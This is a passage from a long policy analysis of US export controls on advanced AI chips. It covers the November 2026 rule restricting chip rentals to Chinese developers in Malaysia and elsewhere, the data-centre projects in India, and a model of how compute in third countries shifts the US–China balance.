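Under the second requirement, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

A company does not need this licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter or other supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. A Japanese or British cloud company that wants chips for Johor does need one, although Japan and Britain were founding signatories of Pax Silica. The Diffusion Rule would have let Japanese and British companies apply for the same approved-operator status as American ones.

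American companies are exempt only from the second requirement. If Microsoft rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, the first requirement would still apply.

| Shipment of advanced chips | Licence enforced before 19 November 2026? | Licence required since? |
|---|---|---|
| To a Malaysian company, for Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| To a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent | Yes | Yes |
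| To an American company in Malaysia, for its own use | No | No, if the supplier files reports |
| To an American company in Malaysia, for a Chinese tenant above the limit | No | Yes |
| To a British company in Norway, for a Chinese tenant above the limit | No | Yes |
| To an Indian company, for Indian customers | No | No |

The first and third rows show how the rule could change who owns compute in Malaysia. A local cloud company now has to wait for US government permission to buy chips, while Amazon or Google can order them freely for a site nearby. This difference would tend to raise *a*, the share of third-country compute that serves the American side, even if every Chinese tenant stayed.

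The rule could also divert projects to countries not on the list. In September, Aolani, a company founded in Singapore, announced plans to install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines. It now needs licences for the chips going to Malaysia. The Philippines is not one of the five countries, so Aolani would need a licence there only if the chips were for Chinese customers above the limit or another restriction applied.

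BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the export control system. Import restrictions could be the most serious of these penalties for Malaysia, since they could affect exporters with no connection to data centres.

### Chip factories and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

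The November rule also tightens the January 2025 controls on foundries. Under those controls, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country to which exports of AI chips need a licence. A company in Malaysia or Singapore will therefore find it harder to have its own advanced chips made in Taiwan. The change could also make it harder for a Chinese developer to order chips through a design company in Southeast Asia.

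BIS also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which it had declined to enforce since May 2025. The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The repeal made the regulations match what BIS enforces again. An exporter that ships to an ordinary Indian buyer no longer depends on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

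### A worked example: 5,000 chips in Johor

Suppose that a Malaysian-owned company runs 5,000 H100s in Johor and has rented a fifth of them to a Chinese AI developer since early 2026:

5,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000 chips for the Chinese customer

1,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 million TPP

The rental is 3.8 million TPP above the limit, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service as it is. Alternatively, it could move 241 of the Chinese developer's chips to other customers, leaving the developer 759 chips with just under 12 million TPP. The developer would keep about three-quarters of its compute, and the operator would no longer need a licence for the service.

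If the chips were B200s, 1,000 of them would total 36 million TPP, three times the limit. The operator could let the customer keep only 333 and would need new users for the other 667.

The company now needs a licence for any new order of advanced chips because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia. If it keeps the Chinese customer above the limit, it also needs one because of that customer. BIS describes this requirement as covering chips destined for use in such a data centre, which seems to include chips the Chinese customer will never use. An order of 50 chips for a Malaysian bank could therefore run into difficulty because the data centre also serves the Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

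If an American company bought the operator, new chips would no longer need a licence merely because they were going to Malaysia. The buyer would still have to get a licence for the Chinese customer or reduce that customer's share.

If the operator ignored the deadline, its 5,000 chips would keep running. Washington could restrict its future supplies, put it on the Entity List or try to prosecute it for an unlicensed transfer. The outcome would depend heavily on whether US officials knew about the customer.

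### Whether earlier rentals were already unlawful

BIS also says in the rule that some earlier data centres with Chinese remote users broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, operators could face penalties for contracts that most of the industry considered legal.

BIS's record makes it hard to argue that ordinary rentals were already illegal. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips without a licence. The 90-day grace period fits that interpretation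 better, since a government would not usually give companies three months to continue an activity it considered illegal.

The government has a better argument about how some operators acquired their chips. In the rule, BIS says that sellers already needed a licence to export chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. If a Singapore company orders servers to a Chinese customer's specification with that customer's money, a prosecutor could argue that it is buying them for the customer and is the owner in name only. This argument is important in the Megaspeed case because Alibaba placed large deposits with the company. It matters much less for a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese tenant.

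### Malaysia's response, and Beijing's

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the rule because the chips were strategic assets, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He argued that the rule would give investors "clear direction", but said Malaysia would ask Washington how it applied to data centres that serve other companies. Malaysia plans to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once it has an answer.

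Johari was more defensive about the past, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules and could not act until Washington identified the companies and produced shipping documents. A week later Malaysia advised its operators to shut out the newly blacklisted Megaspeed companies. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that the trade ministry also corrected the American list, saying that one of the three companies listed under Malaysia was Indonesian and neither ran nor rented a data centre in Malaysia.

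China has warned of countermeasures. It is Malaysia's largest trading partner, so Malaysia could face pressure from China if it enforces the rule and from the United States if it doesn't.

### Lenders and planned projects

Investors reacted quickly, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian engineering contractor that works on data centres, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The 19% fall was the low point of one day's trading, so it is better evidence of alarm than of lasting damage.

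Data centre owners repay their loans from years of rent, and banks can no longer assume that a Chinese tenant will be allowed to stay or that a local operator will receive its chips. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. He expected projects to have trouble raising money if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply.

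Projects that have not opened are most at risk. Fifty-five data centres were operating in November, according to Tan's article in The Business Times, which leaves 62 of the 117 approved projects still to open. Mustaffa's industry sources say data centres with established customers and a wider range of services are safer.

The former project manager who told Mustaffa that half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might not be built also said that operators had signed for so much electricity because they wanted to fix the price early and because the possible profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power. Some of the capacity now in doubt may therefore have been speculative from the start, in which case the rule would be only part of the reason for cancelling it.

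### Does it close the rental route?

The rule will probably stop openly Chinese companies from renting large new clusters abroad without BIS approval, but less visible arrangements are harder to stop. ByteDance could hardly hide a contract for 36,000 chips from their supplier, and a supplier such as Nvidia has too much to lose from an obvious violation.

A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company whose registered owner is a friend or relative in Singapore. The rule covers indirect access and indirect ownership, so this would be illegal if the operator knew about it, but a company registry may list only the registered owner's name. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and BIS blacklisted it in November 2026. A small shell company could complete several training runs in that time. The parent-company test also leaves out a start-up that Chinese founders have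 moved to Singapore, if it has no Chinese parent and its headquarters has really moved.

Rentals below the limit are legal, so a developer could in theory get the compute of 36,000 B200s by renting 333 at each of about 108 unconnected data centres, almost twice the number operating in Malaysia. It could not easily train one frontier model that way, because the chips need fast connections, and networking the sites could make them count as "linked". Serving finished models is easier to divide because each site can answer users' requests independently, so the limit restricts training more than inference.

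Even a single rental below the limit can be useful. DeepSeek reported in its technical paper on V3, a 2024 model, that training took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which match the H100 in processing speed:

2,800,000 chip-hours ÷ 759 chips ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

Frontier training runs now use far more compute than the limit, so a tenant below it could not keep up with the leading laboratories. It could still train a capable specialist model or test ideas for a larger run at home.

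The rule also leaves unclear how BIS will treat several small Chinese tenants in one building. Its summary refers to "companies", while its longer explanation refers to computing power for "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, an operator could serve ten unrelated Chinese developers with 700 H100s each. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would add up the computing power of all its Chinese tenants in the building.

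Chinese developers could also use chips that the rule does not cover. The H20 appears to be one, since it falls just below the controlled categories, and it is good at inference. Huawei's chips are another option, although BIS has warned companies about using them and Huawei makes too few to replace the lost capacity on a large scale.

Chinese developers' largest legal alternative may be to rent chips in the United States. The licence requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply when Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia that rents them to a Chinese developer. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that closing the gap only abroad would move Chinese demand to American data centres. Washington would have more control over the chips there and could order Chinese access cut off without another government's help. But Chinese developers would still be training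 models on American hardware, which the rule is meant to prevent.

Enforcement depends on customer records that few governments collect. BIS can require companies to investigate their customers, but it needs staff to check the answers, and a regulation cannot fund them. If Malaysia's planned law made data centres disclose their customers, BIS could use the disclosures to find violations that operators do not report.

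### The argument in Washington

Supporters see the rule as an overdue correction. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China cannot buy Blackwell chips, so it made little sense to let its companies rent tens of thousands of them in Johor.

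His description fits Blackwell chips better than the H200, which Washington has been willing to license for sale to China since January. The new rule makes the two policies more consistent, because BIS will now review both H200 sales to China and large H200 rentals abroad case by case. Whether the rule stops Chinese developers from using American compute will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS has not published a target.

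Industry's main objection is that the rule burdens many companies to catch a few. A Thai cloud company with no Chinese customers needs a licence for its next server, and an operator in Europe has to investigate the ownership of every large tenant. Some of these companies may lose business to American competitors, or buy Chinese equipment for small projects to avoid the delay. These burdens would be easier to justify if BIS licensed harmless buyers quickly, but it has no record under the new rule yet.

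Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. BIS instead based its rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Wiley notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it, and BIS still regulates the chips behind the service rather than the service itself.

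The difference matters most for chips that operators installed years ago. To regulate those chips, BIS has to treat renting them to a new Chinese tenant as a transfer of the hardware, even though the hardware doesn't move. An operator could challenge that interpretation in court, and the Act would make such a challenge harder. The Act could also let BIS control rentals inside the United States, where there is no export of chips to regulate.

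BIS could still change the rule in response to comments. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as the main issues for companies to raise. But the comment period ends 29 days before existing operators need their licences, so most will probably have to act on the current text.

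## India: American cloud companies and a national chip pool

Indian buyers can still import American AI chips without a licence, whereas buyers in Malaysia have needed one since November 2026. American cloud companies and Indian conglomerates are planning data centres of a gigawatt or more, and the Indian government subsidises a much smaller pool of chips for local developers. Chinese companies have little part in any of this. It is less clear how much of India's compute would serve the American side rather than just India itself.

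### Google at Visakhapatnam

The largest foreign project is in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. Google announced a 1-gigawatt AI hub there in October 2025, with $15 billion of investment between 2026 and 2030. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes three campuses, with the first phase opening in 2028. Google is working with the Indian conglomerate Adani and the telecoms company Airtel.

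Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure in Asia, said in an August interview that Google had broken ground on its 1 GW AI hub in Visakhapatnam in April 2026. He said the first phase needed another 24 to 30 months and the whole hub should be running within five years (Deshmukh, 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*). The state's chief minister has promised an opening on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That is slightly before Smith's earliest date, and on either schedule the hub adds no computing power in India in 2026.

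The budget may not fill the site with chips. At the price in Humain's chip loan, a gigawatt would cost:

$11.7 million per megawatt × 1,000 megawatts = $11.7 billion

That would leave about $3 billion for buildings, power lines and undersea cables. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can probably equip the site for less than Humain would pay, but it may still need more than $15 billion to complete the full gigawatt.

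Google says the hub will improve AI services in India, including tools in Indian languages. The company is also laying cables from Visakhapatnam to Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe, with onward links to the United States. The hub could therefore serve customers in many countries or run jobs for Google's own researchers.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the Indian conglomerates

Microsoft and Amazon already run large cloud businesses from Indian data centres. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030. Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses, including online shopping, so most of it may be unrelated to AI. Neither company publishes how many AI chips it runs in India.

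Indian companies have announced even larger totals. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Reliance, mainly an oil and telecoms company, promised about $110 billion over seven years for AI and data centres, including a multi-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata group's IT company, signed OpenAI as the first customer of its new data-centre business.

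| Project | Announced capacity or investment | Latest known position | Main owner | Main intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 gigawatt | Under construction; first phase due in 2028 | Google | Google and its cloud customers |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Cloud sites running; AI capacity undisclosed | Microsoft | Cloud customers |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, all businesses | Cloud sites running; AI capacity undisclosed | Amazon | Cloud customers |
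| TCS | 100 megawatts, with an option for 1 gigawatt | Agreement announced in February 2026 | TCS | OpenAI |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | Several gigawatts | First 120 megawatts expected in the second half of 2026 | Reliance | Indian consumers and businesses |
| Adani | 5 gigawatts by 2035 | Includes work for Google | Adani and an American partner | Cloud companies |
| Yotta, Delhi | 95,000 Nvidia chips | Planned | Yotta | Companies that rent chips |

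Adding up the capacity column would count some megawatts twice, since Adani's plans include sites for Google. The evidence also varies in quality. The plan listed for Yotta, an Indian company that rents out chips, comes from an article on the trade website Compute Forecast, *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* (2026). Reliance's 120 megawatts is a target its chairman set in February and doesn't show that the machines are running.

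In August 2026 Andhra Pradesh approved another data centre near Visakhapatnam, called AM AI Factory, with an investment of ₹31,387 crore, or more than $3 billion (a crore is 10 million). Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026) reports that it would employ up to 1,000 people.

Property consultancies estimate that India had roughly 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in late 2025, counting ordinary servers as well as those used for AI. That was somewhat more than Malaysia had, though India's population is about 40 times as large.

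### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion at the time) over five years. The mission pays for data, training and research as well as compute. By August 2026 it had brought more than 38,000 chips into a national pool, which start-ups and researchers could rent for about ₹65 an hour, or less than a dollar, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

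Private companies bid to supply these chips, and the government pays part of the rental cost for approved Indian users. The government does not own most of the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders, with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The 38,000 figure covers chips that suppliers have agreed to provide, so some may not yet be installed.

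If the average chip in the national pool matched an H100, the pool would have held about 0.25% of the world's compute in January 2026. If a completed gigawatt at Visakhapatnam had as many H100-equivalents as Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, 2 million, it would have about 50 times the pool's compute.

Published usage is lower still. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned about 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects:

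9,300,000 chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 1,060 chips running for a year

This total probably leaves out the biggest users. In 2025 the government promised 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru that trains models for Indian languages. That allocation alone is about 18 million chip-hours. The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 of them for large models that handle text, images or sound together. It has also ordered its own computer, rated at 1.1 exaflops. If that rating is for 16-bit numbers, the machine equals about 1,100 H100s.

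Known use, including Sarvam's allocation, is less than a tenth of what 38,000 chips could supply in a year. Yet Indian developers were struggling to get chips, memory and power in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). The most likely explanations are that suppliers have not installed all the promised chips or have rented many of them to other customers. Business Standard reported the same month that the pool's suppliers were likely to offer capacity to companies around the world, so chips in the national pool may not be reserved for India.

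Sahdev objects that the mission spends too much on compute, which takes more than 40% of its budget, and too little on data. He argues that chips get cheaper without public money and are nearly worthless after about eight years, while good data in India's many languages will remain scarce. He is right about depreciation, but at least in 2026, the compute shortage weakens the argument that developers can wait for the market to supply cheap compute.

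The Indian government may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026). At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It would entitle the government to a share of any profits but would be far too small to give it control of the company.

### What attracts the builders

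India's February 2026 budget exempted foreign cloud companies until 2047 from tax on the income they earn by serving customers abroad from Indian data centres. Before that, they risked having India tax this income. They have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the usual way. If the data centre belongs to a related company, the tax authorities will accept that company declaring a profit of 15% on its costs. A Google subsidiary that spent $1 billion a year running a data centre could therefore declare $150 million of profit and avoid a dispute about the true figure.

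The exemption rewards companies for using India as an export base. This matters for the two-bloc model because a data centre built only for Indian customers could take on less American research in a crisis than one with customers around the world.

Demand within India is also large. OpenAI's chief executive said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. Serving them from nearby shortens delays, and some data must stay in the country. Since 2018, for example, the central bank has required companies to store payment data in India.

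### Power, water, land and chips

India had more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity by late 2025, so Google's gigawatt would equal about 0.2% of it, a far smaller burden than the Abu Dhabi campus would place on the UAE. India's problem is delivering steady power to a particular site, which requires new lines and substations and, if the company wants clean energy, a way to supply power when there is no sun or wind.

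Local opposition is another constraint. The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), an AFP report from Visakhapatnam, describes excavators clearing forest and farmland, and campaign posters warning that people "cannot drink data". The same newspaper's *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reports that residents fear the effect on the environment.

Google plans to cool the hub with air, and Smith said it would use about as much water as an office of similar size. If so, the objection about water is much weaker, but the complaint about land remains. Air cooling also generally takes more electricity in a hot coastal city. In December 2026, Google and the state government also announced plans for AI hardware assembly, clean energy, education and healthcare in the region, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure*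 (2026). Assembling servers in Andhra Pradesh would create jobs, but India would still depend on foreign chips.

The main difficulty for Indian-owned projects may be paying for chips and getting them delivered. US export licensing is not an obstacle for them. India makes no advanced AI chips, and its buyers compete for the same scarce supply as American hyperscalers, which place much larger orders.

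### India's position under the export rules

India has been in the favoured country group A:5 since 2018, which kept it out of the 2023 chip controls. The November 2026 rule did not change that. An Indian-owned company can buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without a licence, unless they are for a forbidden user or purpose.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended this freedom by applying the middle tier's basic limit of about 50,000 H100s to India. The national pool alone could have used three-quarters of that, although small orders would not have counted toward the limit. Yotta's 95,000 chips would have been nearly twice the limit even if all were H100s, so Yotta would have needed approval as a national operator.

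BIS has repealed that system, so Reliance and Yotta can import chips on the same terms as Google. American companies have no exemption in India like the one they have in Malaysia, so US rules do not favour American ownership of Indian compute.

India's freedom has limits, since the worldwide licence requirements for Chinese-owned buyers and for large rentals to Chinese customers apply there too.

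### Agreements with Washington

India already had access to chips, so its agreements with Washington treat them mainly as goods to buy, whereas the UAE secured its chips with investments and security promises. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (February 2026) records India's intention to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. Under the statement, the two countries will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including AI chips and other goods for data centres. It sets no quantity for these products and contains no guarantee that chips will remain free of licence requirements.

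India also agreed to remove restrictive import licensing for American information technology, according to Aryan (2026). Since 2023 India had required importers of servers to get its government's authorisation, which could delay shipments. South Asian Herald (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment reviews. That could eventually lead to rules on who may use chips in India, but the February framework doesn't contain any.

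India and the US had still not signed the full trade agreement when another round of talks ended in Delhi on 2 December 2026. IANS's *India, US conclude fresh round of trade deal talks* (2026) reports that Indian exports could face American tariffs of up to 25% without a deal, compared with 17% under one. A US trade team planned to discuss AI and data security in India in November, but an Indian official said those talks were separate from the trade negotiations (Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda*, 2026).

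### Why India is not on the list of five

BIS does not appear to have explained why its November rule leaves India off the list of five countries that need licences whoever the chips are for. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, comes closest to explaining it in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). He says the four Southeast Asian countries on the list face the requirement because they acted as transshipment networks, or stopping points for goods on their way elsewhere. This implies that India has not played that role in the trade with China.

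India's diplomatic ties to Washington are a weaker explanation. India signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI security on 15 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026), and BIS filed its rule the next day. But Singapore signed the same declaration and is on the list.

The trade negotiations may have contributed to India's exemption, since a new licence requirement would have been an awkward way to start a round of talks. No source confirms this. If it is true, the exemption is less secure than one based on a low risk of diversion, because the Commerce Secretary can easily add a country to the list.

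### Chips re-exported from India

The best-known case of AI chips leaving India involves Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. At eight chips per server:

1,111 servers × 8 chips ≈ 8,900 chips

According to trade data, many of the servers had reached India from Malaysia. Russia is in US export-control group D:5, so American law required a licence to ship such chips there from any country.

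BIS has also blacklisted Indian companies. *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities* lists five additions in India, along with others in Russia, China, Türkiye, Malaysia and Singapore. BIS's reasons for the whole group include diverting American goods to Russia and supplying blacklisted Chinese entities, but the notice is not specifically about AI chips.

There is no comparable public case of AI chips moving from India to China, and no Chinese company is known to rent a cluster in India as ByteDance does in Malaysia. This is only limited evidence that China isn't getting computing power through India, because investigators and journalists have paid much more attention to Southeast Asia. The Russian shipments also show that a company with no obvious need for AI servers could import and re-export hundreds of them. Because sales to India don't require a licence,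 BIS has no application to examine before such an order ships.

### The case for counting India with the United States

American companies own or will use much of the compute that foreign investors are building. Google will control the chips at Visakhapatnam, Microsoft and Amazon run their own clouds, and OpenAI is the first tenant at TCS. Judged by who uses them, these sites mostly add to the American side.

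India also has its own reasons to keep Chinese companies out. After soldiers from the two countries fought on their disputed border in June 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It had already begun to require government approval for investment from neighbouring countries, and in 2021 it left Huawei out of its 5G trials. A Malaysian data-centre landlord has had commercial reasons to welcome ByteDance, but an Indian one would have to consider whether the Indian government would tolerate the tenant, even if US law allowed the lease.

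Relations between India and China have improved since then. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited China in August 2025, and direct flights resumed that autumn. But letting Chinese developers rent large clusters would be a much bigger step than easing travel and trade, and the border dispute remains unresolved.

### The case for counting India as neutral

Indian governments have long followed a policy of strategic autonomy, working with several powers without allying with any of them. India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS, whose members include China and Russia. It buys Russian weapons and oil.

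In August 2025 the United States punished India for the oil purchases by adding a 25% duty on Indian goods. President Trump removed it in February 2026, according to The News' *Interim trade framework released as India, US restart broader bilateral trade talks* (2026). The dispute did not stop India from importing chips, but it gave Indian officials a reason to worry about relying on American technology.

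A smaller dispute was more directly relevant to computing. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union placed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension. An Indian company had lost access to its email and documents because of a decision made abroad, a risk that advocates of sovereign AI (models and computing under national control) want to reduce.

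The IndiaAI Mission is partly a response to that danger. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in July 2026 that the country would add to its computing capacity (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). But the pool still runs on foreign chips, almost all of them American designs, so it protects Indian users better from a cloud company's decision than from a US export ban.

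### Who controls the compute

The answers differ for a site that Google owns, a site that an Indian company builds for an American tenant, and the national pool.

| Test | Google's hub | TCS's site for OpenAI | The IndiaAI pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | India | India | India |
| Who owns them? | Google | Not disclosed | Mostly private suppliers |
| Who operates them? | Google | TCS, perhaps with OpenAI | The suppliers |
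| Who uses them? | Google and its customers | OpenAI and its customers | Indian developers, and possibly foreign companies |
| Who can cut them off? | Google, under US law, or India | OpenAI, TCS or India | The suppliers or India; Washington through future supplies |

Google's hub should count mainly toward the American total once it opens, minus the capacity Google has committed to Indian customers. The national pool is neutral because it serves Indian developers first and Washington has attached no licence conditions to it. The TCS site would count toward the American total while OpenAI rents it, but if OpenAI left, TCS could offer the space to any customer that US and Indian rules allowed.

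Reliance could change India's overall position more than any of these. If it fills several gigawatts at Jamnagar with its own chips and rents them mainly to Indian businesses, most of India's compute could end up neutral. If it leases the capacity to American companies, most could serve the American side. Its announcements leave both possibilities open. The Chinese share, *c*, would probably stay close to zero either way, so the uncertainty in the two-bloc model is almost entirely about *a*, the American share.

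## The cases compared: how far third-country compute shifts the US–China balance

The main uncertainty in India is how much compute would serve American companies, while in Malaysia it is how much already serves Chinese ones. The Malaysian uncertainty matters more per chip because China has far less compute than the United States. A chip that leaks to a Chinese developer therefore shifts the ratio between the blocs several times as much as a chip an American company gains.

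### Four hosts side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. No government publishes its country's AI capacity, so the figures for Malaysia and India cover data centres of all kinds.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity running | G42's own cloud, size undisclosed; Stargate's first 200 MW unconfirmed | AMD system of up to about 30 MW; Nvidia cloud, size undisclosed | About 1,400 MW of all kinds | About 1,500 MW of all kinds (late 2025) |
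| Planned for 2028 | 1,000 MW at Stargate UAE | About 210–460 MW | 3,000–4,000 MW of all kinds by 2029 | First phase of Google's 1,000 MW hub; 120 MW at Jamnagar |
| Main owner | G42 | Humain | American hyperscalers; Singaporean and Malaysian cloud companies | American hyperscalers; Indian conglomerates |
| Main user | OpenAI, once Stargate opens | Saudi government bodies and businesses | American companies' cloud customers; Chinese developers | American companies' cloud customers; Indian developers |
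| US licence for a local buyer | Not for state agencies, or for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027; otherwise yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known Chinese use | None documented | None documented | ByteDance; Alibaba, reportedly, through Megaspeed | None documented |
| How Washington could cut the supply of new chips | Rewrite its list of approved buyers | Refuse the next licence | Refuse the next licence | Write a new rule |
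| Who else could cut off running chips | OpenAI, Oracle, G42 or the state | Humain or the state | The cloud company or the state | The cloud company or the state |

The lower Saudi figure includes Humain's AMD system, its October 2026 plan for Nvidia chips and the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon. The higher figure also includes another 250 megawatts that AMD, Cisco and Humain hope to start installing in 2027.

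All four countries depend on chips that American companies design, and Huawei makes too few for any of them to switch suppliers quickly. But Washington could stop shipments to some more easily than to others. In Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, BIS can refuse a local buyer's next license application. In India, it would first have to change its regulations in public, which would give Indian companies some warning and their government time to object.

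The countries also have different things to bargain with. The UAE offered money, a site and help in a war. Freifeld reports that BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion when it explained the July rule. Saudi Arabia has comparable wealth but still needs a licence for every sale. India gave up little for its access because it already had it. Malaysia is in the weakest position. Washington mainly wants it to police its data centres, and if it does so strictly, it will lose some of the Chinese tenants who helped to fill them.

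The owner's nationality would be a poor guide for counting each country's compute in the US–China balance, because owners and users often differ, as they do at Stargate UAE and in ByteDance's rented cluster.

### The two-bloc sum

The two-bloc model can be applied country by country. If T₁ is the compute in the first country, a₁ the American share of it and c₁ the Chinese share, and so on for the others, then:

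US bloc = U + a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + …

Chinese bloc = C + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + …

As an invented example, suppose that the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 15 and third countries have 10 between them.

| What happens to the 10 units | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Ratio | Gap | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stay neutral | 100 | 15 | 6.7 | 85 | 19 months |
| All join the United States | 110 | 15 | 7.3 | 95 | 20 months |
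| All leak to China | 100 | 25 | 4.0 | 75 | 14 months |

The last column shows how long the Chinese bloc would take to reach the American bloc's present size if its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's stock has grown since 2022. That time lengthens by about a month if the United States wins over every third country and shortens by five months if it loses them all.

A leaked unit shifts the US–China ratio more than an aligned unit does because the Chinese total is smaller. Adding one unit to the American total raises it by 1%, from 100 to 101, and raises the ratio from 6.67 to 6.73. Adding that unit to the Chinese total instead raises it by nearly 7%, from 15 to 16, and lowers the ratio to 6.25. For small changes, the leaked unit's effect is larger by a factor equal to the ratio itself, so leaks matter more relative to gains as the American lead grows.

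This result depends on using the ratio. If the absolute gap is what matters, alignment and leakage count equally, since 10 units change the gap by 10 whichever side gets them. CSIS describes partnerships abroad as a way to widen the absolute gap, and by that measure the Gulf campuses look more valuable. The ratio is probably the better measure for model development, because each further improvement from scale has generally required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. The absolute quantity matters more for serving customers, because a company that can run another million copies of a model can do that much more work, whatever its rival has.

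Both measures also count all chips equally, although one large cluster is more useful for training than the same chips scattered across many sites. The same amount of leakage can therefore do more damage when the chips are in one cluster.

### The sum with current estimates

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of compute was in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% everywhere else. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is 7.2 if third countries stay neutral, 9.0 if all their compute serves the United States and 2.6 if it all serves China. Both extremes are far-fetched, not least because the 18% includes Europe, Japan and South Korea, so narrower ranges are needed.

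No one has measured the American share, *a*. The governments' 2025 plan for the UAE left about 80% of the chips to buyers other than G42, presumably American operators, and 60% of the power in Humain's October plan is for an American customer. Neither figure describes running capacity. The assumed range of 20% to 80%, with a midpoint of 50%, covers both the case where host countries keep most of their compute and the case where American companies rent most of it.

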